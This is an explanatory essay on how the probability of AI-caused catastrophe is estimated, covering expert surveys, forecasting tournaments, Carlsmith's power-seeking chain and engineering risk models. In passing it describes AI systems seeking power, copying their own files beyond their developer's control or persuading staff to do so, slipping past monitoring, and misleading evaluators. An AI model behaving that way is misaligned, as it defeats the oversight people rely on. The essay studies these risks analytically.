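The participants' estimate for natural pandemics was a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths, but their estimate for AI was the same for both. They apparently thought that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. They also rated nanotechnology weapons as dangerous as AI. Twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology in a group of five risks with a combined chance of 1 in 50, so the poll may partly reflect what worried the participants in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom urged caution. They had left out blank answers, but some people may have left a line blank because they thought the chance was zero.

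Even the format of the answer can affect the estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a test in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer, given in percent, was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

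titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain guesses to move towards a number that people have just seen. The lightning example may have pulled the answers down, but percentages may also push them up, because people rarely use percentages far below 1. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The test covered the general public, so experts might be less easily swayed.

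The organisers then have to combine the answers. Suppose five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. If the last person says 95% instead, the mean rises to 24.2% but the median stays at 5%. The median gives a typical respondent's answer, while the mean suits someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean fails here because a single answer of 0% makes it zero.

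Incentives and feedback can improve forecasts of ordinary events. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under either rule, people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Neither rule can reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the reward.

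### Surveys of AI researchers

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace led the organisation's surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a general question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

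According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported the survey result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. However, the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and it set no deadline.

AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report by Portfolio, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The median doubled while the mean hardly changed, which may be partly because people like round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if that share had been two percentage points lower.

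AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The share of everyone invited who would have answered 10% or more could therefore be far from 51%. It could range from about 5%, if none of the people who didn't respond would have given such an answer, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the range cannot be narrowed using the survey data alone. Grace has replied to critics that misunderstandings lead people to underrate the survey's methods, and that her brief write-up of the 2022 round may have contributed to them.

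AI Impacts also asked different groups of researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. In the latest round, one group gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other gave a 50% chance that by 2098 machines could take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between the two dates in the 2023 round. If the wording of a question can move researchers' dates for a development in their own field by more than half a century, their estimates of what it would do to humanity deserve even less trust.

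Their policy views also match their probability estimates only loosely. About half put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, yet only 34% said that slower development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said that faster development would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Opinion may have changed since 2024, but the surveys also asked different questions.

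### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The tournament's full report gives these median estimates for human extinction by 2100:

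| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes | about 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which both could use the same evidence from geology, astronomy and human survival. Their shared estimate is about 20 times lower than the survival bound at the 10% threshold. They disagreed widely about AI, and by an even larger factor about engineered pathogens. Historical data are of little help in estimating either of these risks.

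The experts also disagreed among themselves. The middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at between 0.25% and 12%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite cash rewards for persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. More discussion is unlikely to resolve such disagreement without new evidence.

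The organisers tried to solve the problem of rewards with reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This has worked well on some practical questions, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. It encourages accuracy if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, but if there is little evidence, people may score better by guessing the popular answer. Now that the medians are public, Narayanan and Kapoor expect future participants to start from them, so later forecasts could agree more without being more accurate.

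### Expert panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of experts and superforecasters whom it questions repeatedly. In late spring 2026, it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians:

| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
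| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Steinhardt used the same 10% threshold and estimated that AI adds 10 percentage points of risk over 25 years, five times the median expert's figure for 2050. Neither figure is comparable with the tournament's extinction forecasts, because extinction would require a far higher death toll.

The experts' medians imply a nearly constant hazard rate of about 0.07% per year until 2030, 0.09% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.06% for the rest of the century. This is surprising for a technology that is improving so fast. Some individuals may have expected a sharp peak, which medians from separate questions would hide. Forecasters may also have chosen a total that felt reasonable and spread it over the available years.

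When the institute asked both groups to assume rapid AI progress, their probability estimates roughly doubled. Optimists and pessimists disagreed more about the size of the risk than about what would change it, and both agreed that slower progress would reduce it by giving society time to adapt.

A summary can also easily change a forecast's meaning, as happened with one of the panel's results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes a correction to the report, which had first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario. If every expert were certain that 23% of panellists would choose the scenario, the average would also be 23%, even though they would all expect only a minority to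 say that rapid progress had happened.

A Delphi study is another way to structure expert judgement. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard and recommended wider use of such methods. It found that researchers often cited poorly produced figures even when better ones existed.

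*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts on AI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless people introduce more safeguards, a figure that apparently comes from this study. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expensive series of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. This is therefore a very different estimate from Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe within a century.

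### What the resolved forecasts show

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
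|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advances in language models probably explain all four of these bad misses, so they aren't independent. The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

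Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the current trend.

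None of this shows which group's extinction forecasts are better. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

The underestimates of AI progress are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but progress is only part of the risk. On Ord's numbers, if he became certain that people will build AI more intelligent than humanity, his estimate of the risk would rise from 10% to 20%. The 2026 panel's estimate also doubled when the panel assumed rapid progress. The remaining uncertainty is about whether people would keep control, and none of the resolved questions tested that.

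More results will arrive in 2030. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, that would support the experts' view of the technology, but it would not show how dangerous the technology is.

### Whether anyone can check skill on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record cannot justify trust in an extinction forecast. Predicting elections accurately does not qualify someone to predict when aliens will land, and they think AI risk is similarly unlike anything forecasters have practised on. They add that exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods.

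To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%. The first is better, but they calculate that showing this reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and the difference in score on those events is small.

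The numbers are this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the choice of events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Detecting a large exaggeration would take even fewer questions. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events with a true probability of one in a million would expect about three to happen, and would almost certainly see none.

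Researchers could therefore test whether people exaggerate rare events in general, although distinguishing a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-a-million risk would take about 30,000 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point is harder to answer, because a thousand questions about earthquakes, bankruptcies and coups would show only how well people forecast those events. Nobody has a similar set of questions about losing control of superhuman AI.

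They also suspect that scoring rules inflate forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so people who are unsure have a reason to avoid very low numbers. But a higher number can also reflect what a forecaster believes. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report the average, 5.05%. A government that shared these beliefs would use the same figure in a cost-benefit analysis.

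Supporters of numerical estimates reply that even a rough number can be informative. For example, titotal notes that people who have no idea of Tanzania's population still know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and their guesses reflect that. But the known populations of other countries limit how wrong such a guess can be, and no such limits exist for extinction. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

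Much of the ten-order-of-magnitude range in these estimates makes no practical difference, because a government would treat 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10 million alike. The important disagreement is whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or to 10%, and the surveys don't resolve that either.

titotal also warns against treating ignorance as a reason for a moderate number. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might modestly give a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The geological estimate is about 1 in 14,000. For Yellowstone, geologists can correct the mistake. Nobody can do the same for AI, so a modest-sounding 5% could be far too high, or too low, without anyone finding out.

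### Who answers

The people who choose to answer a question about extinction may differ from those who do not. These groups answered the AI Impacts question or one close to it:

| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard | 40–60% | 50.5% |

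*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the high Harvard figures partly to self-selection, since people had chosen to attend an event about the risk. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and AI had advanced in the meantime. The summit's question covered only the period before 2100, which should have lowered the answers. People who have studied the subject are also more likely to attend, so the figures cannot be used to separate the effect of selection from that of knowledge.

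Narayanan and Kapoor think selection bias inflates most estimates of AI risk. People often enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes terrible outcomes easier to imagine. In parts of the AI safety community, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about existential risk.

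Other biases could make the estimates too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone might refuse to work on it. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some biases could lower estimates, but they set these aside because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That is a position about policy and does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

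Some experts decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say. A median leaves out people who give no number, as Sandberg and Bostrom's did in 2008.

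### The dispute over Ord's 1 in 10

Ord's estimate for AI equals the median of the latest AI Impacts survey, but the match only weakly supports his estimate. The survey question covered all future time, while his estimate covers a hundred years. Ord also used an earlier AI Impacts survey for the first half of his calculation, and many of the researchers who answered in 2024 could have seen his number.

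One critic of *The Precipice* accepted Ord's 50% chance that people build AI more intelligent than humanity this century, but put the total risk from AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's 10%. They therefore disagree only about what happens after such AI exists. Ord gave a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, while the critic's figures imply 0.1%.

The critic argued that intelligence alone does not bring power. Human intelligence has probably changed little in 10,000 years, but human power has grown enormously because people cooperate in larger groups and build on earlier knowledge. Stalin and Hitler took over existing institutions through political skill and were not the greatest minds of their time. An AI system might also have no reason to seize control, or might seize it and later lose it as its goals changed.

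These are good reasons to doubt that an AI takeover would follow automatically, but they give weaker support for a figure as low as 0.1%. An AI system that could run as many cooperating copies might gain the advantages of a large group, and AI might also learn political skill. The critic called the numbers illustrative and did not want readers to take them very seriously.

The complaint about Ord's method is stronger. He wrote that his numbers drew on more than the arguments in his book, so readers cannot fully check how he reached them. A reader who doesn't already trust his judgement therefore has little reason to prefer 10% to 1%. Ord could reply that a frank personal judgement is still more honest than a precise calculation from invented inputs.

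### Asking language models

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

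Such close agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 independent experts, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the survey question, its published results and Ord's table. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. He concluded that the answers were unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflected an average of what people had written, shaped by the developers' later training.

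Two findings are harder to explain as a simple average. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and models that reasoned for longer kept about the same best guess but raised the upper end of their range. However, price is only a rough guide to capability, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which they might have done if greater capability improved their insight into the danger.

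Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training text. An easier test would be to ask the models for "1 in X" after giving the lightning example. If their median also fell to one in many millions, their agreement on 10% would reflect the form of the question. Until someone runs such tests, the agreement of 241 models on 10% adds almost nothing to the human estimates in their training text. It could even make human estimates harder to interpret, since people who ask a chatbot about AI risk will hear of a consensus that human experts have never reached, and may repeat it in the next survey.

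## Causal models that build the estimate step by step

An event that has never happened may still depend on steps that are easier to judge than the event. A causal model sets out those steps in order. The analyst gives each step a *conditional probability*, which is its chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a laboratory worker has a 1% chance per year of catching a dangerous virus, and an infected worker has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak. The chance that the worker starts an outbreak this way is then 0.1% per year.

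Researchers have used a similar two-step model for risky influenza experiments, in which a laboratory infection is followed by a failure of biosecurity. Beard and colleagues report that Lipsitch and Inglesby, and separately Fouchier, applied this model to the same risk but got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million, because they put different numbers into it. Hellman multiplied estimates for four steps leading from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to a nuclear war, and said he chose his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

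### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to one kind of AI catastrophe. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. He estimated the chance that six things would all be true by 2070.

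| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
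| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith supported each figure with arguments rather than frequencies. For the third step, he expected developers to find it hard to control a system's goals, but he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He gave the fourth step a 35% chance of not happening, partly because smaller accidents would probably come first and people might respond to them. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the defeat of humanity.

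Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. If every step is ten percentage points more likely, with the last one capped at 100%, the total rises from 5.1% to 12.7%. If every step is ten points less likely, it falls to 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third step deserves 30%, 40% or 50%, yet moving all six steps across a similar range changes the total almost eightfold. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but left the six published figures unchanged.

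Someone who regards Carlsmith's first two steps as certain would get 9.9% from the other four. That is about half of Ord's 20% for the chance that humanity loses control of its future once AI more intelligent than people exists. The four steps address the same question as Ord's single number, so most of the uncertainty in his estimate remains, divided among four judgements.

The number of steps can also affect the answer. Many people hesitate to assign more than 90% to any claim about the future. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%, even if both lists describe the same events. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential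 Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, with a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

### Linked steps and missing routes

Multiplying the probabilities of linked steps gives the right answer only if the analyst estimates each one as if the earlier steps had already happened, which is hard to do. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. An analyst who considers each safeguard separately will give it the average, 45%, and multiply the three to get 9%. But the safeguards tend to fail together, so the correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, which is 26%.

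The conditional probabilities in this example are 45%, 72% and 79%. They rise because each failure is evidence that control is hard. Carlsmith intends his figures to be conditional in this way, and he says his third step makes the fourth much more likely. He also warns that people may not adjust enough for the earlier steps, which would make his total too low.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith mentioned that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or that a system lacking one of his three properties might still seek power. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He left out misuse, as well as kinds of misalignment that do not involve seeking power. Kasirzadeh's slow accumulation of damage would not fit his steps either.

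Carlsmith therefore described his estimate as a lower bound. This is correct only if his six figures are not too high. If the third step had a probability of 4% instead of 40%, the total would be 0.5%, and the missing routes might not make up the difference. No observation rules out a total below 5% in the way that humanity's survival rules out high rates of natural extinction.

### Fault trees, event trees and networks

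Engineers have developed more elaborate causal models for accidents that can happen in many ways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It was the first large study to estimate the chance of a disaster in a complex machine by combining the probabilities of smaller failures, a method engineers call *probabilistic risk assessment*.

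The study used two kinds of diagram. A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. If an outcome requires several independent failures, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one of several independent failures is enough, they calculate the chance that none occurs and subtract it from 1.

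Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance per year of copying its own files onto computers outside its developer's control, and a 1% chance of persuading an employee to copy them. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. If monitoring misses 10% of such attempts, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.3%. Engineers can add a *leak* term for routes that nobody has listed. A leak of 1% would raise the total to 1.3%, so most of the risk would come from the term that gives no detail about how an escape would happen.

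Engineers know a reactor's parts well, so they can keep a low probability for causes the model omits (the leak). Jackson and colleagues argue that the method fits AI poorly without major changes, since general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to notice. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for AI because developers train systems instead of specifying how each part should behave.

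Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI in 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors start with a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. This can uncover routes that a list of popular scenarios would miss, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

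Wisakanto and colleagues then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood. They suggest multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 5.1%, but an assessor still has to choose the band, usually by judgement.

A *Bayesian network* can represent the links between steps that a simple chain tends to leave out. Each event is a point in a diagram, with arrows from the events that influence it and a table of conditional probabilities. The three safeguards above form a small network in which the difficulty of controlling AI has an arrow to each safeguard. The failure of one safeguard raises the probability that AI is hard to control, and therefore the probability that the other two will fail.

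These tables grow quickly. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to situations where attackers and defenders respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume their inputs are independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

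### Starting from the harm that criminals already do

Analysts can model misuse differently, because criminals were active before AI could help them. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI developed a method for estimating the harm that would occur without AI, and then how much AI adds to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

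The researchers chose nine scenarios that were realistic and that AI seemed likely to affect, out of 560 possible combinations of types of attacker, target and attack. They studied one in most depth, a ransomware attack on a small business. The attackers are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They break in through a program connected to the internet, lock the victim's files, and demand money both to unlock them and to keep stolen data private.

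The next stage was to build a model of each scenario from four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divided the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the expected damage rises to $72 million. That is 3.6 times as much, although no factor has grown by more than 60%, because the factors are multiplied together.

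The third stage was to estimate the baseline from police and government data, reports by security companies and past cases. Much of this information came from the few years before criminals widely used AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such reviews work, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that one expert was checking, and he objected to all three. This very small test suggests that he would notice a planted error, but it doesn't show that the other nine values were right.

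The team then chose two sets of 40 tasks as a measure of AI's ability that it could connect to the four factors. Cybench consists of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither tests how well AI can deceive people, which matters in many attacks.

In the fifth stage, the team asked experts how AI would change each factor. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model had ten factors, each linked to five tasks of increasing difficulty, so a full set would be 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, experts assumed that AI could solve a particular task and all easier ones, then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They discussed their answers and then estimated again.

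The last stage was a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which carries the experts' uncertainty through to the final estimate. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of results. In the ransomware scenario, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the results because a minority of very high ones raised it.

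The simulations suggested that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The team used human experts' estimates only for the ransomware scenario. For the others, it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's.

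The human answers also had problems. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even so, someone who disagrees can dispute a particular factor, and later crime figures can test the prediction. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays level, at least one of its inputs must be wrong.

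### Loss of control has no baseline

Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to loss of control, but they note that this risk has no baseline in the usual sense. Without AI, no AI system can escape human control, so the rate is exactly zero. This figure is accurate but useless as a starting point, because zero multiplied by any increase is still zero. All of the risk is therefore uplift, which analysts must estimate without a frequency to build on.

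If an expert overestimates AI's effect on ransomware by a factor of two, the total will be twice as high as it should be, but it will still be based on a level of crime that investigators have observed. Carlsmith's total has no observed baseline, so nothing in the calculation corrects it if his estimates for several steps are too high. Researchers can measure how often AI agents break rules in tests, which is relevant to his fourth step, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how often such behaviour leads to a permanent loss of human power.

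Misuse does not always have a good baseline either. Terrorists have carried out so few biological attacks that their recent record gives only an upper bound on the rate. Twenty years without a large attack would limit the rate to about 0.12 per year at the 10% threshold, or an 11% chance in any one year. If AI tripled that rate, the limit on the yearly chance would be 29%. Some analysts instead estimate what would follow from a stated finding, such as AI enabling an extra 10% of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. They don't have to predict the finding, but they still rely on judgement to get from student skills to an epidemic.

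Even the ransomware baseline describes ordinary crime, not global catastrophe. Murray and colleagues' ranges cover uncertainty about average damage, so they probably underestimate the total if a few attacks cause most of the harm, as happens with epidemics. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately. That would require extrapolating beyond the largest attack on record, with the same difficulties as for eruptions and epidemics.

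The baseline will also become harder to update once most criminals use AI, because nobody will be able to observe what they would have done without it. Researchers could then compare volunteers with and without AI, as one laboratory trial has done for biology, but volunteers may not behave like criminals.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every causal model can fail in a way that its own numbers leave out, because the reasoning behind it may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) proposed a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory, its model and its calculations are all correct. Then

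P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

An analyst's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a careful study puts a risk at one in a billion, one such study in a thousand contains a serious error, and the risk would be one in a thousand if this study contained such an error. The possibility of error then adds one in a million to the estimate, making the total about a thousand times the study's own result. A more precise calculation would barely change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

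The effect is smaller for an estimate that is already high, and it can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose Carlsmith's argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total risk is then 3.8% if the risk with an unsound argument is 1%, and 9.5% if it is 20%. Carlsmith gave two reasons to doubt his own argument. He felt that such specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

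The formula makes it hard to use a causal model to show that AI risk is very low. Someone who wants to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000, and who thinks the risk would be 1% if the argument failed, must be at least 99% sure of the argument. The 1% must come from elsewhere, since the argument cannot supply the risk in cases where it is wrong. Freitas-Groff's reference classes are one possible source, and they averaged either 3.8% or 0.03%. If the argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, those averages would add 0.38% or 0.003% to the total, so the total would still depend on the weak reference classes.

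### Models that nobody can check against outcomes

Jackson and colleagues, who based their paper on a workshop with 22 experts, identified validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no catastrophe of the kind that AI modellers fear has happened, and waiting for one to test the model would defeat its purpose. Near misses are also poorly documented.

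Modellers can check parts of their work. In a *sensitivity analysis*, they change one input and see how much the result changes. Raising Carlsmith's last step, on whether losing power would be a catastrophe, from 95% to 100% adds only 0.3 percentage points to the total, whereas raising his third, on how hard it is to build safe systems, from 40% to 80% doubles it. Research on the third step would therefore improve his estimate much more than philosophical work on the last. Experiments can also test single steps, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps inexperienced hackers. A model could pass all these checks and still leave out the most important route to catastrophe.

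Past data can partly test estimates of cybercrime risk, but sources differ on how much damage attacks cause, and databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped exploit them. The workshop participants also worried about using language models in place of experts. Such a model would help judge the danger of systems like itself, and a capable one might have learned to give misleading answers.

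Many participants expected the field to need several models of each risk instead of a single best one. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well before. AI risk models have no such history, so analysts would have to choose the weights by judgement. Models that share an assumption could also agree and all be wrong. But agreement can still be useful, because if several models rank the same safety measure as the most effective, a government can act on that ranking even if the models' estimates of total risk are far apart.

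Participants also thought that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a small share of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound helps a company decide which danger to address first, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound. Adding scenarios does not provide one unless someone can show that the list is nearly complete. For cyberattacks, analysts have an established catalogue of methods to work through, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

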